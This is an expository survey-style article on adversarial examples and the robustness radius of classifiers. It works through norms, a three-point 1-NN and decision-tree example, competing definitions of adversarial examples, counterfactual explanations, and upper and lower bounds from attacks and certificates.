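# Adversarial examples and the robustness radius for classifiers with complicated decision regions

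## Classifiers as divisions of space

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier changes its answer. The robustness radius of a classifier at a given input is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the answer. Researchers study both to learn how far they can trust a classifier when its inputs are noisy or when somebody is trying to fool it.

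A classifier takes an input, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is the standard toy problem in this literature, stores each digit as 28 × 28 grey pixels. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. In general, with d numbers per input and C possible labels, a classifier is a function f from d-dimensional space to the set {1, …, C}. The decision region of "3" is the set of all points that f labels "3". The regions don't overlap, and together they fill the whole space, including the vast parts where no real digit falls, so even random static is labeled as a digit. The border between regions is the decision boundary.

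How much harm small alterations can do depends on this division. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, make this precise for two labels. Suppose an attacker can move any input by a distance of up to r. For a classifier f, some share of inputs have a differently labelled point within that distance, and this share depends only on f's decision regions and the distribution of inputs. Let f's excess error be the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve without an attacker. Under attack, f's excess error is at most its excess error without an attack plus this share, and at least half that sum. Two classifiers with the same regions are therefore equally fragile, however they compute their labels. The method of computation does affect how hard it is to find the nearest border.

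### Measuring a change

An attacker changes an input by adding a list of d numbers, δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), to it coordinate by coordinate. Deciding whether δ is small requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring its size. Three norms are in common use. The last column shows the size under each norm of a change of 2 in one coordinate and 4 in another.

| Norm | Size of δ | Size of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
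| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes, \|δ₁\| + … + \|δ_d\| | 6 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) | about 4.47 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change, max \|δᵢ\| | 4 |

An attacker trying to keep a perturbation small will change the input differently depending on the norm. According to Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, ℓ1 encourages changes confined to a few coordinates, ℓ2 encourages small changes that are less localised, and ℓ∞ encourages changes spread evenly over all coordinates, since changing one more coordinate by the same amount does not increase the norm. They also use ℓ0, which counts the altered coordinates regardless of the size of each change.

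Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Turning a single MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms. Lightening every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. A classifier can therefore be robust in one norm and weak in another, and sometimes this is unavoidable because no single boundary is best in every norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives an example with two classes on concentric spheres. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both classes in ℓ∞ passes close to the inner sphere in ℓ2, and the ℓ2 gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

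### Nearest neighbours and the Voronoi diagram

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, needs little training beyond storing the labelled examples. Given a new point, it computes the distance to every stored example, picks the k closest, and returns the most common label among them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses Euclidean distance, though other distances work too. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), the two labels are 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 when the k labels add up to at least k/2, so ties go to 1.

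The classifier uses one distance to pick the neighbours. The perturbation norm, which may be a different distance, measures the size of the attacker's change to the input.

The example used from here on has three training points in the plane, with a₁ = (0, 4) and a₂ = (4, 0) in class A and b = (2, 4) in class B. The classifier is 1-NN with Euclidean distance, and the test point is z = (0, 0). The point z is at distance 4 from both a₁ and a₂, and at distance √(2² + 4²) = √20 ≈ 4.47 from b. The two nearest points tie, but both belong to A, so the classifier labels z as A. In ℓ∞, b would also be at distance 4 and all three points would tie, so the choice of distance matters even in this small example.

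With k = 1, every training point has a territory, the set of inputs that are closer to it than to any other training point. This is its Voronoi cell, and the cells together form the Voronoi diagram. To draw the diagram, start from the condition that a point (x₁, x₂) is at least as close to b as to a₁:

(x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 4)² ≤ x₁² + (x₂ − 4)²

The squares of x₁ and x₂ cancel, which leaves x₁ ≥ 1. The same calculation for b against a₂ gives x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 1)/2. The cell of b is the wedge where both inequalities hold. Its tip is at (1, 1), which is at distance √10 from all three training points. Three borders start at the tip. The border between a₁ and b goes straight up, and the border between b and a₂ goes up and to the right with slope ½. The border between a₁ and a₂ goes down and to the left along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and passes through z.

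That diagonal border has label A on both sides, so it is not part of the decision boundary. The decision region of A consists of two cells joined together. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Each cell is convex, because it consists of the points that satisfy a set of conditions of the kind just computed, and each condition keeps only the points on one side of a straight line. (The cancellation of squares is special to Euclidean distance. With ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance, a cell need not be convex.) The region of A is not convex. Both a₁ and a₂ lie in it, but the point halfway between them, (2, 2), gets the label B because it is 2 away from b and about 2.83 away from each of the other labelled points.

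With k = 3, all three training points vote on every input, so A wins two to one everywhere and the region of B disappears. No adversarial example then exists at z or anywhere else, but the classifier gets b wrong.

### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree uses a chain of threshold tests instead of distances. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) defines a tree as either a leaf, which has a label, or a node, which has one coordinate, a threshold and two smaller trees. At each node, an input goes to the left tree if its value in that coordinate is at most the threshold, and to the right tree otherwise, until it reaches a leaf. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that the usual algorithms build a tree from the root, picking the coordinate and threshold that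 score best on some measure of how well the split sorts the labels, then repeating this within each part. Each choice is the best one locally, with no guarantee about the tree as a whole.

One tree that classifies all three training points correctly first tests whether x₂ ≤ 2. If so, it outputs A. If not, it tests whether x₁ ≤ 1, and outputs A if so and B otherwise. Like 1-NN, it labels z as A, but its region for B is the rectangular corner where x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 2, while the 1-NN region for B is a slanted wedge. Every region of a tree that tests one coordinate at a time is a union of boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

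People usually combine trees into an ensemble. In the ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues study, each leaf holds a number instead of a label. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the ensemble adds up the numbers in those leaves and uses the sign of the total to choose between two labels. With more than two labels, each leaf holds one number per label, and the ensemble picks the label with the largest total. Random forests and boosted trees are both ensembles of this kind. In boosted trees, the training algorithm adds trees one at a time to correct the total so far. These models do well in practice. Chen and colleagues report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, a boosted-tree package.

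### Neural networks and the slope of a score

A neural network computes one score per label and returns the label with the largest score. The label jumps at a decision boundary, as it does for any classifier that uses more than one label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the underlying score, rather than the label, is continuous. A tree ensemble's score, the sum of its leaf values, changes in steps, because changing a coordinate leaves the score unchanged unless the coordinate crosses a threshold.

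Because a network's score varies smoothly, it has a gradient, a list of how fast the score rises or falls with each input coordinate. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper from 2013 that went online four years later, write it out for a small network. Let s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each of m hidden units computes u_k = s(Σⱼ v_kj xⱼ + b_k), and the network's score is g = s(Σ_k w_k u_k + b), where the v, w and b are numbers fixed in training. Then

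∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k u_k (1 − u_k) v_ki

Everything on the right is either a weight or a value the network has already computed. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient, take a small step in the direction that lowers the score of the current label, and repeat until the label changes.

This works only where the score has a slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues found that their networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers they tried. The score was nearly flat far from the boundary, and the descent stalled after a few steps for most of the malicious files in the test. When they added a second term that pulls the search towards known harmless files, the descent resumed. The early failures therefore reflected the difficulty of the search and did not show that the networks were robust.

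Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the start of the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues extended such attacks to curved boundaries and tried them on software that detects malicious PDF files; adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector. Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the closest image, in ℓ2, to which a network gives a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to tell from the original. Random noise does far less damage. A network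 still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly under noise of standard deviation 1, which made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Biggio and colleagues left decision trees and k-NN to future work. Kantchelian and colleagues studied tree ensembles in 2015, and Wang and colleagues introduced an exact method for 1-NN in 2019.

### What makes decision regions complicated

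The methods left for later are local classifiers, which *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) contrasts with parametric ones. Parametric classifiers, such as linear classifiers and neural networks, are trained by tuning a fixed set of weights, and one training example can shift the boundary even far from that example. The answer of a local classifier, such as k-NN, a decision tree or a random forest, depends mainly on the labelled points near the input. Its output is also constant over whole patches of space. The *Decision Trees* page in the manual of scikit-learn, a software library, describes a tree as "a piecewise constant approximation", and the same description fits k-NN. The gradient of such a function is zero inside every patch and does not exist on the borders. At z in the three-point example, a small step in any direction still gives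 the label A, which doesn't show where B begins.

This does not make local classifiers safer. Chen and colleagues attacked boosted ensembles of 200 trees using only the model's predictions, and the changes that fooled the ensembles on MNIST looked like faint noise. Kantchelian and colleagues compared tree ensembles with several other models, including a neural network, on a digit-recognition task. The tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to fool, though their accuracy was competitive.

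Without gradients, a different kind of search is needed, and the main difficulty is the shape of the regions. Finding the point closest to z inside one convex piece with flat sides is a routine optimisation problem. But a decision region is usually a non-convex union of many such pieces, and the closest point in one piece may be much farther away than the closest point in another, so the search has to compare pieces. The number of pieces is modest for 1-NN or a single tree but can become extremely large for larger k or for many trees together. Neural networks also have non-convex regions, and Szegedy and colleagues could find only approximate answers. For k-NN and trees, though, one can write every piece explicitly as a list of linear inequalities with a single label, and Yang and colleagues use these lists to build their attack.

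## What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is, roughly, a slightly altered input that changes a classifier's answer, but definitions differ in what they compare the new answer with. Let f be the classifier, x the original input, x' the altered one, and c(x) the true label of x, for instance the digit that people agree an image shows. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature, which compare f(x') with f(x), c(x) and c(x') respectively. The first three names in the table are theirs. A fourth definition relies on human perception. All four usually require x' to lie near x, most often within some distance r.

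| Definition | x' is an adversarial example for x if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ c(x') |
| Perceptual | f(x') ≠ f(x), and a person sees no difference between x and x' |

### Who uses which

Yang and colleagues use the prediction-change definition in their work on local classifiers, and Diochnos and colleagues attribute it to Szegedy and colleagues as well. The definition doesn't use true labels, so a computer can check it for any pair of inputs. The robustness radius is based on this definition, and from here on "adversarial example" has this meaning unless another is named.

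The corrupted-instance definition treats x' as a damaged copy of x, from which the classifier should still recover the label of x. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) adopt it in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* to study how many queries an attacker needs. They remark that the literature usually uses f(x) in place of the true label c(x), and that their version is stricter because it gives an upper bound. The two conditions are the same when f classifies x correctly. When f misclassifies x, x' = x already satisfies f(x') ≠ c(x), so the share of vulnerable inputs includes all of the classifier's ordinary errors. Yang and colleagues also count ordinary errors against a classifier in their score, astuteness at radius r, which is the probability that f labels a random example correctly and gives the same label to every input closer than r. Apart from inputs at exactly distance r, this is one minus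 Głuch and Urbanke's adversarial risk.

The error region is the set of inputs that f gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues recommend defining an adversarial example by default as an altered input x' in this region, because this guarantees that f misclassifies x'. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the same condition as the broadest meaning of the term, but say it is hard to work with because it requires knowing the true label of every altered input. Głuch and Urbanke also use it, without saying so. They define risk by the original input's true label, c(x), but their main theorem is about alterations that push inputs into the error region. The two definitions agree as long as the true label stays constant within the attacker's reach. That is a reasonable assumption in their nearest-neighbour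 example, where the two classes lie on parallel lines a distance s apart and the attacker can move a point by only s/10.

Definitions of adversarial examples are often motivated by human perception but use a norm to measure the change to the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts with two pictures that look identical to the human eye, then considers small values of ‖x − x'‖. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives a formal definition with a separate term for the output that a human would perceive. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for testing with human participants whether attacks with no norm limit meet the perceptual definition. A person must give x' the same label as x and, looking at x' alone, must not notice that it has been modified.

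### Four hard cases

The definitions disagree when f already misclassifies x, as happens to b in the three-point example when k = 3 and the label is A everywhere. Under prediction change, b looks perfectly robust, but under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, b is itself an adversarial example at distance zero. Prediction change also counts an altered input as adversarial when a small alteration moves it from a wrong region into the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) avoid both problems by considering only inputs with f(x) = c(x).

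A more troublesome case is when x' truly belongs to the other class. If z really is an A in the 1-NN example, the classifier is right about both z and b. With no limit on distance, b is still an adversarial example for z under prediction change, because f(b) ≠ f(z), and under the corrupted-instance definition, because f(b) ≠ c(z). Only the error-region definition excludes it. Prediction change is also symmetric, so z is an adversarial example for b. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this as an ambiguity in the usual definition, since the original input could be considered adversarial relative to its neighbour.

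A limit of r < √20 rules out b as an alteration of z, but if the limit is too large for some other pair of points, a classifier can gain robustness only by losing accuracy. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) illustrates this with a point of class A at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1). At r = 1, each is within reach of the other, so a classifier that labels everything within distance 1 of the first point as A must mislabel the second. The same happens to a₁ and b at r = 2. Diochnos and colleagues point out that even a classifier that is always right can look fragile under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, although its robustness is infinite under the error-region definition.

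Some inputs that pass the prediction-change test could not occur. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The network outputs a prediction for all of these inputs, so they pass the test.

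The usual remedy, restricting the search to permitted values, doesn't exclude every meaningless input. Random static has valid pixel values but shows no digit, so c(x') is undefined. Tramèr and colleagues let c return a "garbage" label for such inputs and require f to be correct only on the rest. Without that exemption, all static would be in the error region, since f must output some digit. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, likewise reserves the word "adversarial" for inputs that have a true label. The corrupted-instance definition avoids the problem because it uses only c(x).

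Finally, x' may be equally close to both classes. The point (1, 3) is at distance √2 from both a₁ and b, so 1-NN needs a tie-breaking rule. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) always breaks ties in favour of one class, called the positive class. The point (1, 3) is therefore an adversarial example for z if B is the positive class. If A is positive, (1, 3) is not an adversarial example, but the points just to its right are. With k = 1 and Euclidean distance, the rule affects only points on the border between the classes.

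When k is even, the tie rule can decide the label of whole regions. Barceló and colleagues give the example of 2-NN on a line, with the odd numbers positive and the even numbers negative. Every vote is tied, so if ties count as positive, every point is labelled positive, including the even numbers. The three-point example with k = 2 is similar. The two points nearest to z are a₁ and a₂, so z gets the label A. But wherever b is not the farthest of the three points, the vote is one to one. If ties go to A, the whole plane is labelled A and z has no adversarial example. If ties go to B, even a₁ and a₂ are labelled B. The definition of f must therefore include a tie rule before any of the four definitions can be applied.

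### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which the prediction-change and error-region definitions agree. The classifier must be right about x, so that f(x) = c(x), and the true label must not change nearby, so that c(x') = c(x) for every x' within distance r. Then f(x), c(x) and c(x') are all the same label, so comparing f(x') with any of them gives the same result. The first condition alone is enough for the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions to agree, and the second alone is enough for the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions to agree.

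A labelled test set is enough to check whether the classifier is right about x. It is harder to establish that the true label stays constant within distance r of x, because data can only refute this assumption. Two examples with different true labels at distance r or less refute it. If differently labelled examples are always more than 2r apart, the balls of radius r around them do not overlap, so giving every point in a ball the label of its centre is consistent with the data. The assumption could still be false, because an image that people would label differently may lie well inside one of those balls but be missing from the data.

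The perceptual definition agrees with the others only if the norm also tracks what people notice, and for photographs it does not. Tramèr and colleagues show a picture of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Because the two changes are the same size, no choice of r allows the noise and forbids the pineapple. The subject is interesting because people and machines respond differently to the same changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) observes that the perturbations that fool neural networks still do not fool humans.

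### When the truth changes and the answer does not

A change to an input can also cause an error by changing the true answer while the classifier's prediction stays the same. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of random zeros and ones, where the distance between two inputs is the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when the first 5 positions are all 1, but the classifier has learned to require that the first 20 all be 1. It is wrong on only about 3% of inputs. According to the paper's formula, changing its prediction takes |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) flips on average, where |h| is the number of positions the classifier checks, so about 10 flips here. Producing an error takes only about 2.5 flips on average, because setting the first 5 positions to 1 makes the true answer "yes" while the classifier still predicts "no". Measuring robustness by prediction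 changes therefore makes this classifier look about four times as robust as it is.

Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, and the ordinary kind sensitivity-based. For a correctly classified x, an invariance-based example x' must lie within distance r of x and satisfy f(x') = f(x), while c(x') must differ from c(x) and not be garbage. Without the distance limit, the definition would be trivial, because an attacker could start from an 8 and submit any unaltered digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

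One study made invariance-based examples for MNIST by finding the training image of a different digit that was closest to a given test image, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and using it as a guide for altering the test image. The researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded. A separate attack, which limited the number of altered pixels instead, succeeded on 55 of 100 images and typically changed about 25 of the 784 pixels.

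They then tested a network with a mathematical proof of robustness. For 87% of test digits, the proof guarantees the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-made alterations, the network agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that f(x') = c(x), which is robustness in the corrupted-instance sense, and for many of these images c(x') differed from c(x).

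Hardened networks did worse than undefended ones on this test. When automatic changes of up to 0.4 per pixel led people to label an image differently, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, and a hardened model called Binary-ABS 8% of the time. Hardened models can still do well on the normal test set because MNIST is so regular that simple features help predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, though it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits during training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

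A limit of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. The result is therefore partly a warning against choosing r too large. But Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained against changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones, so a small r does not remove the problem entirely. They used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

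Kim and colleagues propose a way to avoid setting one limit for all points. Their attacker may move a data point by up to r, but not out of its Voronoi cell, so no data point can turn into another. In the three-point example, a₁ can move to the right only as far as the border at x₁ = 1, however large r is. For r below half the smallest distance between data points, this gives the same score as the standard test. For large r, 1-NN scores perfectly on the training data, and they prove that any other classifier that does so can differ from it only on the cell borders. The score then measures agreement with 1-NN, which is useful for judging a neural network but can't show whether 1-NN itself is right in the gaps between data points.

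A better distance would help in principle. Suppose some distance placed every input closer to all inputs of its own true class than to any input of another class. A nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would then need only one labelled example per class to classify every input correctly. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

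### Counterfactual explanations

Somebody whom a bank has turned down for a loan may want to know what would have had to be different. Wachter and colleagues propose answers of the form "if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have been offered a loan". They call these counterfactual explanations. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that works:

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x)

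where d is a distance. With a norm as the distance, this is exactly how Yang and colleagues define an optimal adversarial example. Barceló and colleagues use the same condition, f(x') ≠ f(x), to define counterfactual explanations for k-NN. In one of their examples, a 1-NN classifier trained on black-and-white 4s and 9s labels an image as 4, and the closest counterfactual changes 13 pixels to make it a 9. An attacker and an explainer can use the same algorithm, and results on how long the search takes apply to both.

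Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning, because people can make sense of a change in income but not of scattered pixel changes. Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a classifier that is always correct. Given an image of a 3, the nearest image that this classifier labels 9 is a genuine 9. That image is a counterfactual, but Freiesleben would not call it adversarial because the classifier has not been fooled. Most of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Under prediction change, the closest counterfactual and the optimal adversarial example are identical. Freiesleben also requires x'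 to be misclassified, and so to lie in the error region, which means the two can differ. The practical methods also differ in detail. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which they are equivalent and upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

The purpose affects which distance makes sense. An attacker often wants to spread a change thinly so that nobody notices it, whereas an explanation should involve few variables. Wachter and colleagues therefore use ℓ1, after dividing each change by a measure of how much that variable typically varies in the data. For one law student, the resulting explanation changed only the exam score. If it had been 34 instead of 39, the predicted grade would have been average. Freiesleben contrasts two ways of getting a loan application approved.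 An explanation might be that the applicant would need to earn €5,000 more a year and have one loan fewer, while an attacker might claim to own two more pets.

An attacker can also settle for an x' that is somewhat farther away than necessary. The extra distance is riskier in a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben imagines one that switches the applicant's gender from female to male in addition to making the changes that matter. The switch doesn't affect the decision, but the applicant would reasonably conclude that it did.

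Even a closest x' may not be the whole explanation, because several can be equally close. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three yes/no inputs, where the classifier outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. At (1, 0, 0) the output is 0, and flipping either x₂ or x₃ changes it to 1. An attacker needs only one of these flips, but under the reading of counterfactuals that the paper formalises, the explanation has to cover all the closest alternatives, so here it is "x₂ or x₃".

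## The robustness radius and the optimal adversarial example

An input can have several closest alternatives, but they all lie at the same distance from it. For a classifier f and an input x, this distance is the robustness radius:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ‖x' − x‖ : f(x') ≠ f(x) }

The infimum, "inf", of a set of distances is the largest number that none of them falls below. An optimal adversarial example is a point x' that f labels differently from x and lies at exactly this distance from x. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) gave an early version of the robustness radius for neural networks in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They call f robust at x for a threshold ε if every point within ℓ∞ distance ε of x has the same label as x, and they define ρ(f, x) as the infimum of the thresholds for which f is not robust at x.

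### The radius in the three-point example

1-NN labels z = (0, 0) as A, so any adversarial example for z must lie in the cell of b, where x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 1)/2. Together these conditions give x₂ ≥ 1, so both coordinates of every point in the cell are at least 1. At the tip, (1, 1), both equal 1. Increasing a positive coordinate never reduces the distance from z in any of the three norms, so the tip is the closest point to z in all of them.

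The decision tree from the first section also labels z as A. Its region for B is the corner where x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 2, which comes closest to z at (1, 2). 3-NN answers A everywhere, so there are no distances to take the infimum of, and the radius is infinite by convention. The radii at z are:

| Norm | 1-NN | Decision tree | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
| ℓ2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | √5 ≈ 2.236 | ∞ |
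| ℓ1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |

The closest point usually depends on the norm. Near the training point a₂ = (4, 0), the border is the straight line x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives the distance from x to a straight border w·x + w₀ = 0 as |w·x + w₀| divided by a norm of w. That norm is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ radius, ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 radius, and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 radius. At a₂ the numerator is 5 and w is (1, −2), so the radius is 5/3 in ℓ∞, √5 in ℓ2 and 5/2 in ℓ1. The closest points, in the same order, are (7/3, 5/3), (3, 2) and (4, 5/2). The ℓ∞ attacker changes both coordinates by the same amount, and the ℓ1 attacker changes only one.

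### When there is no closest point

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* defines the radius as an infimum, while Yang and colleagues define it as a minimum. A minimum must be the distance to a closest adversarial example, which may not exist. Suppose 1-NN breaks ties in favour of A. The tip (1, 1) is equally far from all three training points, so it gets the label A. The points (1.01, 1.01) and (1.001, 1.001) get the label B, as do points on the same line even closer to the tip. Their distances from z approach √2 but never reach it. The radius is still √2, but z has no optimal adversarial example. If ties go to B, the tip is an optimal adversarial example, and the infimum is also a minimum.

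The tree has the same gap whatever the tie rule, because its region for B excludes the points where x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 2. Yang and colleagues' proof uses such strict inequalities to describe the regions of trees, so technically their minimum should be an infimum. This hardly matters in practice, because an attacker can step over the border by a billionth. Also, if each pixel can take only 256 values, there are finitely many images, so there is a closest image with a different label whenever any image has a different label.

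Papers also differ about inputs whose radius is exactly r. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* counts them as robust at r, while Bastani and colleagues count them as failures. If ties go to A, no change of ℓ∞ size 1 fools the classifier at z, but z counts as a failure at ε = 1 under Bastani and colleagues' convention.

The definition of an adversarial example makes a bigger difference. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) bases the radius on the corrupted-instance definition, so the radius is zero wherever f is already wrong.

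### Upper and lower bounds

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, since the closest adversarial example can't be farther away than the one the attacker found. In the example, b is an adversarial example for z at ℓ2 distance 4.47. An attacker who moves in a straight line from b towards z stays in the cell of b as far as (1, 2), which lowers the bound to 2.236.

A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound on the radius, because a better attack might succeed. A lower bound requires a proof, which a certificate supplies. Every point labelled B has x₁ ≥ 1, so no change smaller than 1 in any norm can alter the label of z. In ℓ2, the radius therefore lies between 1 and 2.236. In ℓ∞, the distance to the tip equals the certified lower bound of 1, so the radius is exactly 1.

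Yang and colleagues note that an attack that provably returns a closest adversarial example certifies the robustness radius on its own, as well as fooling the classifier. The next section shows how to build such an attack for 1-NN. Without a proof that nothing lies closer, an attack that happens to find (1, 1) gives only an upper bound on the radius.

Upper bounds from ordinary attacks can be far too high. Yang and colleagues compressed each MNIST image to 25 numbers scaled between 0 and 1, then attacked a 1-NN classifier that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. The exact mean ℓ∞ radius was 0.070. Three earlier attacks gave 0.161, 0.251 and 0.262, so even the lowest estimate was more than twice the exact value.

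Loose bounds can also make a comparison misleading. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples found with Szegedy and colleagues' search method. The new network was more robust than the original when measured with that method, but Bastani and colleagues' own, more accurate search found no improvement. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, reduce this risk by running several attacks and keeping the shortest distance that any of them finds for each input. They suggest rejecting a new defence early if its score on a test that uses less compute is already below an established defence's score on the full test, since further searching can only lower the new defence's score. This comparison holds only for the measured scores, because a stronger attack could lower the established defence's score too.

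Certificates, by contrast, can underestimate the robustness radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes them as sound but not complete, meaning that a certificate guarantees stability, but the lack of one doesn't imply that an attack exists. A common certificate for neural networks uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input. In ℓ2, the gap between the two highest scores, divided by L√2, is a certificate. With L = 1 and top scores of 3.0 and 1.6, no change of length 0.98 or less can alter the label. But Brau and colleagues point out that the easy way to bound L, multiplying the constants of the separate layers, usually gives far too large a value and so a tiny certificate. A network that is hard to fool may therefore have no useful certificate of this kind.

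### Smallest change or fixed budget

Massena and colleagues distinguish two questions about an attacker: how badly the classifier can do under a fixed budget, and what budget is needed to cause a fixed amount of damage. For a single input, the first question is whether a change of size r can alter the label, and the answer to the second is ρ.

Knowing ρ answers the first question for every budget except possibly r = ρ, where the answer may depend on how ties are treated. Finding ρ from answers to that question takes repeated tests. Brau and colleagues describe a bisection that uses a complete verifier, a program that either proves robustness at a given budget or returns a counterexample. At z, where the ℓ2 radius is known to be at most 2.236, the verifier proves robustness at 1.118, finds a counterexample at 1.677, and proves robustness again at 1.398. The radius therefore lies between 1.398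 and 1.677, and each further test at the midpoint at least halves the interval.

Most published comparisons fix the budget. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results for only one budget. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack at one budget per norm. An attack designed for a fixed budget has some advantage at that budget. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own combination of smallest-change attacks on 13 networks. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points more on average, but in ℓ2 the smallest-change attacks reduced it by 1.5 points more.

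### From one input to many

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* points out that only a constant classifier would count as robust if robustness required a radius of at least r at every possible input. If f uses two labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between a point with one label and a point with the other, and inputs close to the change have radii close to zero.

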